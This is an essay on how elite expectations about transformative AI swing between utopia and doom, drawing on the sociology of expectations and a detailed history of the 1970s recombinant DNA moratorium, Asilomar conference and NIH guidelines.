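# How expectations about transformative AI swing between utopia and doom

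## How shared expectations shape a technology

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers and their backers have forecast it since the field began in the 1950s, predicting both an age of abundance and a catastrophe that humanity might not survive. The prevailing mood has swung between the two several times. It swung again in September 2026, when the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development.

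A fairly small elite sets this mood: laboratory heads, senior researchers, funders, senior officials and the commentators they read. They announce expectations, which are publicly stated beliefs about a technology's future that others can act on. A scientist's private suspicion that a machine will soon outthink its makers changes nothing, but if the scientist tells a minister, the minister has a reason to open a budget or draft a law.

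Some expectations are performative, meaning they help bring about what they describe. In a bank run, for example, depositors hear that a bank will fail, withdraw their money and so make it fail. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, applies the same logic to technology. A technology that people expect to succeed attracts users, suppliers and engineers, whose efforts make it cheaper and better until it does succeed. Joly's examples include Moore's Law, the forecast that chipmakers would keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years. Calling the forecast a law makes it look inescapable, and it comes close to fulfilling itself as long as firms spend enough to keep up with it. But expectations are not always enough. In the early 1990s, surgeons, companies and patients' groups expected pig organs to make up for the shortage of human ones, yet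 such transplants are still not routine.

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how shared beliefs about a technology's future arise, spread and affect what gets built. Its practitioners leave forecasting to others and study the future as an object that people use in the present, as Brown and Michael put it in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003). Most of their early cases came from medicine, nanotechnology and energy. The Expectations Network, which scholars of the subject formed in 2002, wrote in *About the network* that new fields rely heavily on visionary claims and that the early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows. This finding describes many fields taken together, so it cannot settle whether a particular forecast is wrong, and a forecast that serves its author's interests may still be correct.

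Particular expectations often rest on a sociotechnical imaginary, a collectively held, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. Imaginaries change more slowly than the expectations that rest on them. Hopes for a single product can collapse within months, while hopes for a whole field tend to last longer, and an imaginary can survive several failed generations of the technology that was supposed to realise it. The founding statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind express this kind of vision. The computer scientist Morris (2026) recounts in *VET* that all three companies began with the stated aim of creating very capable AI for the benefit of humanity.

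### From promise to obligation

In the early 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described a promise-requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise becomes a task that a field must deliver, which leads to new promises. One of the cases he studied, partly with the philosopher of science Arie Rip, was membrane technology. Membranes are thin sheets that let some substances through and hold others back. Kidney dialysis and a common way of taking the salt out of seawater both depend on them.

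Shared expectations about a technology start with a name. People who make membranes for hospitals have no obvious reason to see people who make them for waterworks as colleagues. Once someone speaks of "membrane technology" as one field with one future, their scattered efforts look like the early stage of something large. Joly makes the same observation about the words "biotechnology" and "nanotechnology", which people coined partly to attract resources. Funders can put money into a field more easily than into scattered projects.

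Next, companies and ministries accept the promise that membranes are worth pursuing, often because they fear that a rival will succeed first. Their agreement gives the researchers a protected space, meaning money and time without a demand for immediate returns.

The promise then becomes a requirement. Once a research programme has taken money on the promise that membranes can clean industrial waste water cheaply, it has to produce a membrane that does so at a stated price and rate of flow. Researchers who never made the promise are bound by it too, because they must write their proposals against its targets, and a laboratory that ignores the targets looks as if it has fallen behind. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe the same shift from diffuse promises to requirements, and add that the gap between the promise and the reality may or may not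 narrow.

People compare the results with the targets. Success makes the field more credible and tempts its leaders to promise more. After a shortfall, funders may wait, researchers may redefine the goal, or support may gradually disappear. In each case, someone makes a revised promise and the cycle repeats.

The cycle doesn't require anyone to lie, or even to exaggerate much. This makes it more useful than a simple complaint about hype, because it explains how sincere people can end up bound to a goal that none of them would have chosen alone. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how the new technology then comes to seem necessary, and how the many people whose cooperation it needs come to support the same future.

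Sometimes a field promises more than its work can deliver and goes through a hype-disappointment cycle, in which expectations and attention rise, then fall when results lag. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, uses van Lente's work to explain why the fall is often sudden even though doubts build gradually. As problems mount, a technology's advocates have to promote it harder to keep their backers, so public confidence stays high while private confidence sinks. Eventually they can't keep this up, and support collapses. Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, followed this pattern in Britain. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading firm there, almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had gone undisclosed.

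Brown also considers who bears the losses. Entrepreneurs and scientists can often move to a new field that has not yet produced disappointments, but this is harder for patients and small investors. In Iceland, the government encouraged citizens to buy shares in deCODE, a company that planned to mine the country's genetic records for new drugs. After the company listed, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

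### Who doubts and who forgets

People in the same field at the same moment can hold very different expectations, and much of the difference depends on how close they are to the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying how the United States came to regard its nuclear missiles as accurate, and he later described the general pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998). The people who do the tests are fairly uncertain about a technology, because they know what can go wrong. People at a middle distance, who are committed to the technology but do not produce it, doubt it least. Outsiders and people who back a competing technology are furthest from the work and doubt it most. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was in this last group. He favoured bombers and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue.

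For AI, the trough predicts that investors, officials and enthusiastic commentators will be more confident that the technology will work than the engineers who train the systems, and that backers of rival approaches will be the most sceptical. The prediction covers fear as well as hope, because a person has to be confident that a technology will work before being terrified of it.

Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation. They interviewed scientists, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, asking them to recall their past expectations and to judge newer fields such as stem cells. Nearly everyone described early excitement about pig organs, followed by unforeseen trouble. One British company had expected to start trials on patients in 1996. A regulator recalled that the technique had seemed "just round the corner".

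A kidney surgeon and a researcher at the Roslin Institute in Scotland, which cloned Dolly the sheep, drew different lessons from the failure of pig-to-human transplants. The surgeon thought stem cells would meet no comparable obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a human goes against nature and using human cells does not. He blamed the failure on the use of pigs, so it did not weaken his confidence in stem cells. The researcher expected stem cells to run into the same problems, and blamed the pressure to raise money. In their small sample, Brown and Michael found that people close to laboratory work generally applied the lesson of one technology to the next, while people further away tended to treat the old technology as a special case.

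Optimists also benefit from how people remember. Looking back, people tend to explain a success or failure by the properties of the device, and to revise what they once expected to fit what happened. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which introduced a collection of research on the subject, treated this short memory as a regular feature of innovation, along with the differences between insiders and users. It would explain why a field's backers can be disappointed twice by much the same promise.

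The trough has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, many people occupy more than one place on the graph. A scientist who runs a company can be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors, and Brown and Michael see no need to suppose that the scientist feels any contradiction. Heads of AI companies are in the same position. Second, the trough predicts where doubt will appear, but it doesn't establish whether the doubters or the believers have judged the technology correctly. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent time among scientists who build computer models of the climate, and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' faults. It was also difficult to say who counted as a producer, since many groups contributed to each model.

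### The trouble with Gartner's curve

Outside universities, most people who know of these ideas know them from a drawing. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, a consultant in her first year at the research firm Gartner, sketched a line that rises steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough), and then climbs gently to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts now place hundreds of technologies on such curves each year, and clients use them to decide when to invest. Fenn presents the curve as simply describing a pattern that would occur anyway.

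Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, counts the hype cycle among the folk theories of people who work with new technology. A folk theory here is a generalisation that people in a trade share because it helps them decide what to do next. It has some basis in experience but is "not necessarily systematically checked", as the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) quotes Rip. According to another account of his argument, *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Rip regards the curve as a plausible story that people have mistaken for an empirical finding. He also worries that if people believe every technology must pass through a peak of inflated expectations, they will begin to see inflating them as acceptable, or even necessary.

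Brown and Michael object that the curve rests on circular reasoning. To place a technology on it, an analyst has to know how mature the technology is, and the usual sign of immaturity is that people are making extravagant claims for it. But the curve is supposed to explain why people make extravagant claims for immature technologies. An observer who relies on it therefore cannot separate the state of the evidence from what people say about the technology.

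The right-hand side of the drawing is also a problem, because it shows every technology recovering and some do not. The Roslin researcher described xenotransplantation as on a long slope out, with no way of knowing whether a second phase would ever come. Other technologies never have a peak. In the 1980s newspapers and politicians were fascinated by industrial robots and took little notice of programmable logic controllers, which run factory machinery and arguably changed manufacturing more. These cases don't show that booms and busts are imaginary, but they do mean that "we are at the peak" is a guess about the future, even if it sounds like a measurement.

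### Utopia and doom

The vertical axis of Gartner's curve runs only from excitement to disappointment, so the curve can't show dread, which usually grows alongside excitement. Brown calls risk and opportunity the flip sides of the same overblown expectations, each inflating the other. Selin (2006) found contrary expectations about nanotechnology, from medical and industrial marvels to "grey goo", a mass of machines that copy themselves out of control. Joly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the wider the claims for an innovation, the stronger its opponents' story against it.

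Joly also argues that a promise must be both credible, so that people believe the technology will work, and legitimate, so that they think it worth having. Someone who warns that AI will overpower humanity treats its promoters' boldest claim as credible but attacks the technology's legitimacy. Some critics object to such warnings as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps to advertise it.

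Morris's framework shows how different expectations about AI resemble each other. It sorts talk about AI along three dimensions. Valence is whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad. Effectiveness is how powerful and reliable the speaker thinks it is. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects technical progress, adoption and effects on society to happen, and the three may move at different speeds. Morris uses these dimensions to describe four stances that are common in the American media. The one labelled "Hype" is what utopia means in discussions of AI, the belief that very capable machines will soon cure diseases and make everyone rich.

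| Stance | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype (utopia) | Strongly positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Strongly negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Strongly negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris uses "denial" for the view that AI does not work as its makers claim and does damage anyway. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue along these lines in their book *The AI Con*. Morris sees a tension in this view because its holders often say both that AI is useless and that organisations will adopt it too fast, although a bad tool can do harm if it is widely used. "Normalcy" is the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, a major invention that took decades to spread.

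The table may explain why opinion can shift so easily from utopia to doom. Someone who expects abundance has to change their mind about both how powerful the technology is and how quickly it will arrive before they accept Normalcy. They can move to Doom by changing their mind only about whether it will turn out well, without learning anything new about the technology. Some people hold both views at once. Morris cites essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of Hype, and lists both men among the signatories of a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

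That overlap also shows a weakness in the scheme. A single scale from bad to good does not distinguish how terrible an outcome would be from how likely the speaker thinks it is. Morris places the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton under Doom, and reports that Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10%, 20% or even 50%. At the lower figures, Hinton thinks a good outcome is more likely, but is alarmed because disaster would be so bad. Morris works from well-known books and essays, so the framework describes a range of positions but does not measure how common each one is. Morris also judges each position. For instance, Morris argues that AI's recent results in mathematics and computer security show that the pace of change Normalcy predicts is too slow. A reader can use the three dimensions without accepting those judgements.

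### When does a change count as distortion?

If elite opinion can turn this easily, its effect on budgets and laws is a serious matter. Distortion is a change in money, staff or rules that follows a change in expectations and that the evidence did not justify. A laboratory director who learns of a new danger and hires people to work on it is also responding to changed expectations, but this is not distortion because the evidence justifies the decision. New evidence is one possible cause of a swing, alongside money, politics and the media. To identify distortion, an investigator has to answer three difficult questions.

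It is often hard to tell whether priorities changed without a change in the evidence. In 2003 the British health department promised £10 million over three years to revive research on gene therapy. Six months earlier, as Brown points out, doctors had suspended trials after two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. The funding seems to have gone against the evidence, but the French doctors had also given working immune systems to most of the children they treated, which a sensible official could have found encouraging. Evidence about a young technology is nearly always mixed. An outsider who asks the experts to interpret it faces the problem of the certainty trough, and one who judges by the general excitement faces Brown and Michael's circle. The best available remedy is to list what researchers had published or observed before opinion changed, and check whether it could have justified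 the change. This is especially hard with AI, because the companies hold much of the evidence and their heads are among the people whose opinions are in question.

Joly describes how molecular biologists in the 1980s presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Research on genetically modified crops then drew in money and talent, and ecological farming methods were left on the margins. This does not show that farmers were worse off, because an option that nobody funds produces no results to compare with those of the chosen path. Joly admits that nobody can show the chosen path to be the best one, or refute a person who claims that another would have been better. A new programme may also bring in new money and take nothing from the old ones. The claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms already happening therefore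 needs evidence that a particular programme shrank because another grew.

*Did the change outlast the expectation?* A temporary surge of money may do little harm, while a law or an institution can keep reflecting a forecast that everyone has abandoned. The British committee that regulated xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon among its members but no neurologist, because its founders assumed its work would concern whole organs. Some researchers later turned to transplanting animal cells into the brain, and one of the regulators told Brown and Michael that the membership still reflected the old assumption. Cases as clear as this are rare. A rule that outlasts its original reason may have gained a better one since, and it is seldom clear when an expectation ended, because its supporters tend to rename it and carry on. The question also takes years to answer, so nobody can answer it yet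 for whatever AI companies and governments changed in 2026.

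## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to industry, 1973 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven leading American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, because they feared creating new diseases. In October 1980 investors rushed to buy shares in Genentech, a company built on the same technique. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) suggests that this may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, partly because the dispute over it coincided with the photocopier and with new American laws on open government. The accidents the biologists feared have not happened, and some of the promised medicines have arrived, so we can compare expectations with outcomes.

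### What the biologists feared

DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually contains the instructions for making one protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different sources, often different species. Biologists cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut it at particular points. For example, a biologist cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome, then cuts up a frog's DNA and mixes the two. Some of the frog's fragments stick to the open ends of the plasmid and close the ring again. The biologist puts the ring into a bacterium, where it copies itself whenever the cell divides, so one frog gene soon becomes billions. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the frog's protein.

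*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) puts the foreign share of a recombinant organism's DNA at less than one part in a thousand. But biologists' preferred bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Decades of use had made it arguably the best-understood species, humans included, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

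In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the hybrid would multiply in *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. He worried that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which might survive in the gut or pass the viral genes to the bacteria already living there. Those bacteria could spread from person to person, and the genes might turn human cells cancerous. Nobody could estimate the probability of any of these steps. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

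People soon thought of other dangers. Bacteria might acquire the gene for botulinum toxin or resistance to antibiotics. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss worried about gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, the tough material in plants, because people need it as roughage. Ananda Chakrabarty, who wanted to make such bacteria, thought they would let people in hungry countries get calories from food they could not otherwise digest. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes both men from *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy. Neither man had any data on what the bacteria would do in a human being.

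The alarm followed a jump in 1973 in the number of people who could create a dangerous organism by accident. Knowledge of the danger itself barely changed. In January, Berg and others held a conference on tumour viruses, where about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. Five months later, at another meeting, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described a restriction enzyme that left "sticky" ends on whatever DNA it cut. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to splice plasmids together. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Splicing had previously taken great skill and many enzymes, but now almost any competent laboratory could do it.

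The mood of the time also mattered. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how opposition to the Vietnam War had led radical and reforming scientists who wanted their profession to answer for its effects on society to form organisations. Mertz had recently been a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where protest was part of daily life. Pollack compared the state of the research to the years before Hiroshima.

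### The pause and the vote

The scientists who had heard Boyer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. It also asked for care with animal DNA in general, for rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and for an international meeting. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, which admitted that its concerns were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments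 might never happen.

Time's *Doomsday* reported that Berg had been shocked to learn that some of the scientists who wrote asking for plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Even so, everyone appears to have obeyed the letter's request for a moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It had no legal force, so the only pressure to comply came from journals, colleagues and funders. Berg later told the assembled scientists that the letter's writers had not foreseen how it would affect them. Outsiders probably concluded that the danger had to be serious if the people with most to gain from the work had stopped.

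The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, roughly 90 of them American, and Berg drew up the final list himself. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until it ended. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting day by day. Donald Fredrickson had a stake in the story because he later issued the rules as NIH director, but he records plenty that is unflattering.

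Each group of specialists suspected that outsiders would restrict its work. Berg and others noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough badly, because in the trough the people who do the work are the ones who doubt it, while scientists at Asilomar doubted the work of others.

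James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter in July. But on the second day he called for an end to the pause, without the strict categories that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH and one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Her question is a good test for any reversal of opinion, and nothing published in those months would have answered it. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard, then argued for biological containment, which meant crippling the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory.

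On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the legal consequences if someone fell ill. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the experiments. The scientists were frightened, and by most accounts more willing to agree on rules. The organisers worked through the night on a draft. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it, but Brenner forced one, and the conference backed the final statement overwhelmingly. The four or five people who voted against it included Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics. Cohen objected that he was being asked to endorse wording he had not seen.

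The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) ended the pause for most work and sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, each with matching safeguards. It deferred a few experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous germs. Its most important idea was that safeguards would start strict and scientists would revise them as they learned more, because many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". Since the conference planned for relaxation from the start, the later loosening of the rules does not by itself prove that anyone gave in to pressure.

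### Rules, a city council and sixteen bills

On 23 June 1976, the NIH announced rules that bound its own laboratories and everyone it funded, but not private companies (NIH, 1976). The rules combined two scales, one of which was physical containment. It started at P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital laboratory. P2 laboratories used safety cabinets for some operations, P3 laboratories also drew air inwards to keep germs from drifting out, and in P4 laboratories scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

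Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the usual K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does not normally settle in the human gut. EK2 required a weakened strain and laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million of its plasmids would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Riskier sources of DNA required higher combinations of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment. Random fragments of monkey or human DNA needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reported that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so in practice such work needed one of the country's very few P4 laboratories.

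Singer also lists what the NIH prohibited. Scientists could not clone DNA from the most dangerous germs or genes for the deadliest toxins, make plant diseases worse, spread drug resistance to germs that did not acquire it naturally, or release any engineered organism into the environment. They had to keep cultures that made harmful products below ten litres, although the NIH's advisory committee could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

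People outside the laboratories had begun to ask why biologists should decide this alone. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People had circulated an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work while a review board studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

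Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Much of their concern was that the NIH rules did not cover industry. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees, but members disagreed about many of the provisions, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Congress passed no such bill in 1978 either.

### Why the rules loosened

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially on 22 December 1978. It lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted the safest ones, and created a procedure for anyone to propose further changes. It then amended the rules about every three months until August 1982. New evidence, fear of legislation and the prospect of profit are all relevant to these decisions, and the order of events helps to separate their effects.

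| Year | Evidence about risk | Rules | Money and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Very little | Asilomar statement | Lawyers warn of liability |
| 1976 | Very little | First NIH guidelines | Boyer co-founds Genentech; Cambridge calls a halt |
| 1977 | Falmouth workshop | NIH proposes revisions | Sixteen bills in Congress |
| 1978 | Workshops on viruses and plant diseases | First large relaxation, in December | Bacterial insulin; no law passes |
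| 1979 | Polyoma results; NIH plan for assessing risk | Further relaxation | More investment in biotechnology |
| 1980 | Risk assessment continues | Advice on large-scale production | Genentech sells shares |
| 1982 | Risk assessment continues | Further relaxation, in August | Bacterial insulin wins approval |

In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of epidemics, because a bacterium needs many separate traits to colonise people and make them ill. This reasonable conclusion removed the most frightening scenario, but some of the evidence for it was two years old. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and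 one working group had included similar calculations in its report. Fredrickson says the debate had moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them. The specialists at Falmouth had the right training and examined the evidence properly.

The polyoma experiments tested something close to Pollack's original fear. Wallace Rowe, a virologist on the committee that wrote the NIH rules, ran them with Malcolm Martin and other NIH colleagues in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Polyoma virus infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. Infected mice produce antibodies, so a blood test reveals even a slight infection. The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put these into K-12, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not become infected. The team also spliced the viral DNA into lambda, a virus that attacks *E. coli*. Injecting lambda that carried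 two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end infected some mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

Most biologists concluded that splicing had made a dangerous virus much safer. Critics answered that lambda had never before been able to give a mouse polyoma, so the experiment had created a new, if inefficient, route of infection. The experiment also used a weak laboratory strain, and it could show whether bacteria delivered a working virus but not what they might do if they produced a toxin or a hormone in the gut. Krimsky judged that the NIH's risk experiments left some core questions unresolved.

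The polyoma papers appeared in March 1979, and the NIH did not settle its plan for a risk-assessment programme until September 1979, both after the first large relaxation of the rules. Officials may have heard early results, since the work was done at their own institution, but the case they published in December 1978 rested mainly on expert meetings. The evidence justified easing the rules for K-12 but was weaker for other organisms. The later amendments had stronger support, because by then thousands of laboratories had used the technique without any known accident.

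The threat of legislation made scientists stricter in 1975, when they hoped that rules of their own would keep politicians away, but by 1977 it gave them a reason to play down the danger. Singer had written in 1976 that she and her colleagues were trying to stop any interest in legislation, because a law would be inflexible. In 1977 David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter and served on the committee that wrote the rules, warned of a costly bureaucracy that would only hold back benefits such as insulin. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* treats the reassessment of risk as a political as well as a scientific process, with Falmouth and similar meetings as the means of closing the controversy. The conclusions reached at Falmouth could still have been right. Scientists had good reasons for their new view, but they also needed it to head off legislation, and that need probably affected how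 quickly and loudly they announced it.

Profit became a factor later than the popular account suggests. In September 1978 Genentech, which Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson, announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle, and several people in the debate predicted a shortage. Eli Lilly, the largest American insulin producer, had sent someone to Asilomar. Berg believes the prospect of commercial products made Congress lose interest in restrictions. The announcement cannot explain the content of the NIH revision three months later, because the proposals had been public since 1977. It is a more plausible influence on the later period, when the NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

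Genentech's share offering came too late to have caused the main change in expectations, but it showed how far they had moved. On 14 October 1980 the company sold a million shares at $35, and within an hour the price had passed $80, although the company had no medicine of its own on the market. Time, which had published *Doomsday* in April 1977, ran a piece called "Shaping life in the lab" in 1981, and Newsweek had already written of "DNA's new miracles". Hopes and fears also overlapped. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article for Science for the People's magazine, described remarkable applications and grim hazards appearing on the horizon together.

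### Delayed experiments and missing questions

Some of these changes are easier than others to call distortion, meaning a change that the evidence did not justify. The 1974 pause was easy to defend because it covered a narrow set of experiments for a limited period, at a time when nobody could estimate the risk. The detailed ranking of hazards in 1976 was harder to defend, since its levels were guesses, and Fredrickson calls the hierarchy proposed at Asilomar arbitrary. Berg has said that he and his colleagues overestimated the risks but had no data to go on. Some biologists reply that they should have known better, because microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. Grace found no strong argument for safety that scientists clearly should have seen in 1975, and leaves the question open.

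The most obvious drawback of the rules was delay. Scientists put off cloning tumour viruses, and those who studied mammalian genes had to wait for high-containment space. Watson complained of losing about two years to thinking about regulations instead of science. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to try cloning the human insulin gene, because they needed P4 facilities. Genentech's scientists avoided the problem by building their insulin genes from chemicals, since the rules treated synthetic DNA more leniently than DNA from human cells. So the rules may have influenced who won the race to produce human insulin. They didn't hold back the field for long, and a few lost years are hard to weigh against the safer habits that biologists learned. Many of them had come from biochemistry and were still sucking cultures into glass pipettes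 by mouth. Experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour litres of live bacteria down the sink.

The organisers of Asilomar also excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons, as the virologist David Baltimore announced when he opened the conference. Berg and Singer later explained that these possibilities were distant, that time was short, and that scientists had no special authority over them. This reasoning was sensible for a meeting of three and a half days, but weapons proved to be the more serious danger. One working group had wanted an international treaty to ban military uses, and after the conference Baltimore wrote to the American arms control agency to ask whether the existing convention on biological weapons covered the new technique. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant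 DNA in their weapons programme. Baltimore also thinks that worry about engineered germs drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more useful to an attacker.

Asilomar also left out the question of ownership. In November 1974, four months after Boyer and Cohen signed the moratorium letter and three months before the conference, their universities applied for a patent on the splicing method. The NIH took up ownership separately, in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Krimsky complains that the conference considered only experiments its participants wanted to do, and so ignored commercial and other uses. The critics have a strong point here, since two people at the meeting, or at least their employers, had a financial interest in who owned the method.

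Some of the rules have lasted longer than the fear that led to them. Local biosafety committees, which since 1978 have had to include at least two members from outside the institution, still review experiments. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) replaced all earlier versions almost two decades after the first. By 1990 the national advisory committee was considering experiments that put new genes into cancer patients, a subject that Asilomar had set aside. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) the NIH proposed to abolish the committee, but after objections it kept a smaller one without the power to approve experiments. Because the committee had moved on to a different danger, its survival is weak evidence that the early fear distorted policy. The NIH loosened other rules as companies came forward with products, including the ban on releasing engineered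 organisms and the ten-litre limit.

### Was Asilomar a success?

Berg always thought the Asilomar conference had succeeded. He argued that the scientists with most to gain had earned public trust by raising the danger themselves, trust they would have lost if outsiders had raised it first, and that they had also gained rules that could change as they learned. He credited the presence of journalists, the decision to discuss science as well as risk, and the limit on the agenda. Stanley Cohen remembered it as closer to a religious revival, where people with other opinions were afraid to speak, and Boyer called it a nightmare. All three accounts should be treated with caution, because Berg was proud of the event, while Cohen and Boyer had been delayed by the rules and later prospered from the technique.

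In the popular version, scientists foresaw a danger, paused their research, agreed on safeguards and resumed. Grace, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group worried about advanced AI, examined the records and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church to see what the case could teach. Parts of the popular version are accurate. Scientists did persuade each other to stop without a law requiring it, and companies followed rules that did not bind them, partly because they had more money for safety than universities and more to lose from an accident.

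Other parts hold up less well. The experiments the scientists feared were already possible, so they were not looking far ahead. Fear of liability and regulation was a large part of their motive, and the organisers edited the statement after the vote. Above all, nobody knows whether the safeguards would have worked, because there was almost nothing for them to stop. Church and his colleagues later found that crippled strains of *E. coli* could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary ones, which are plentiful in guts and sewers. Grace points out that even a good safeguard may achieve little against a very dangerous germ. If an organism that could end civilisation escaped about once a month, halving the chance of escape would delay the disaster by roughly a month.

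J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, focuses more on how people use the memory of Asilomar than on whether the conference worked. In *Remembering the Future* (2015) he argues that the story lets scientists decide when a technology raises a public question and what that question is, leaving politicians and citizens to react to a problem that experts have already defined. On this view, the organisers erred before any vote, when they turned a dispute about power over living things into one about laboratory containment.

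The Cambridge board is the best evidence on whether laypeople should have helped set the rules, and it supports both sides. Its members had no training in biology and reached nearly the same conclusion as the biologists, so there was little reason to exclude laypeople, but including them would probably have changed the laboratory rules very little. Hurlbut's argument is stronger on the subjects that were left out, because the board also spent most of its time on safety.

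Asilomar has become a model for other fields, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to draft principles. The model may not work as well elsewhere. Baltimore and Berg both say it suits questions that are mainly scientific, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that today's larger fields and stronger commercial pressures would make a voluntary agreement harder. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to settle such matters with the public before companies have much at stake.

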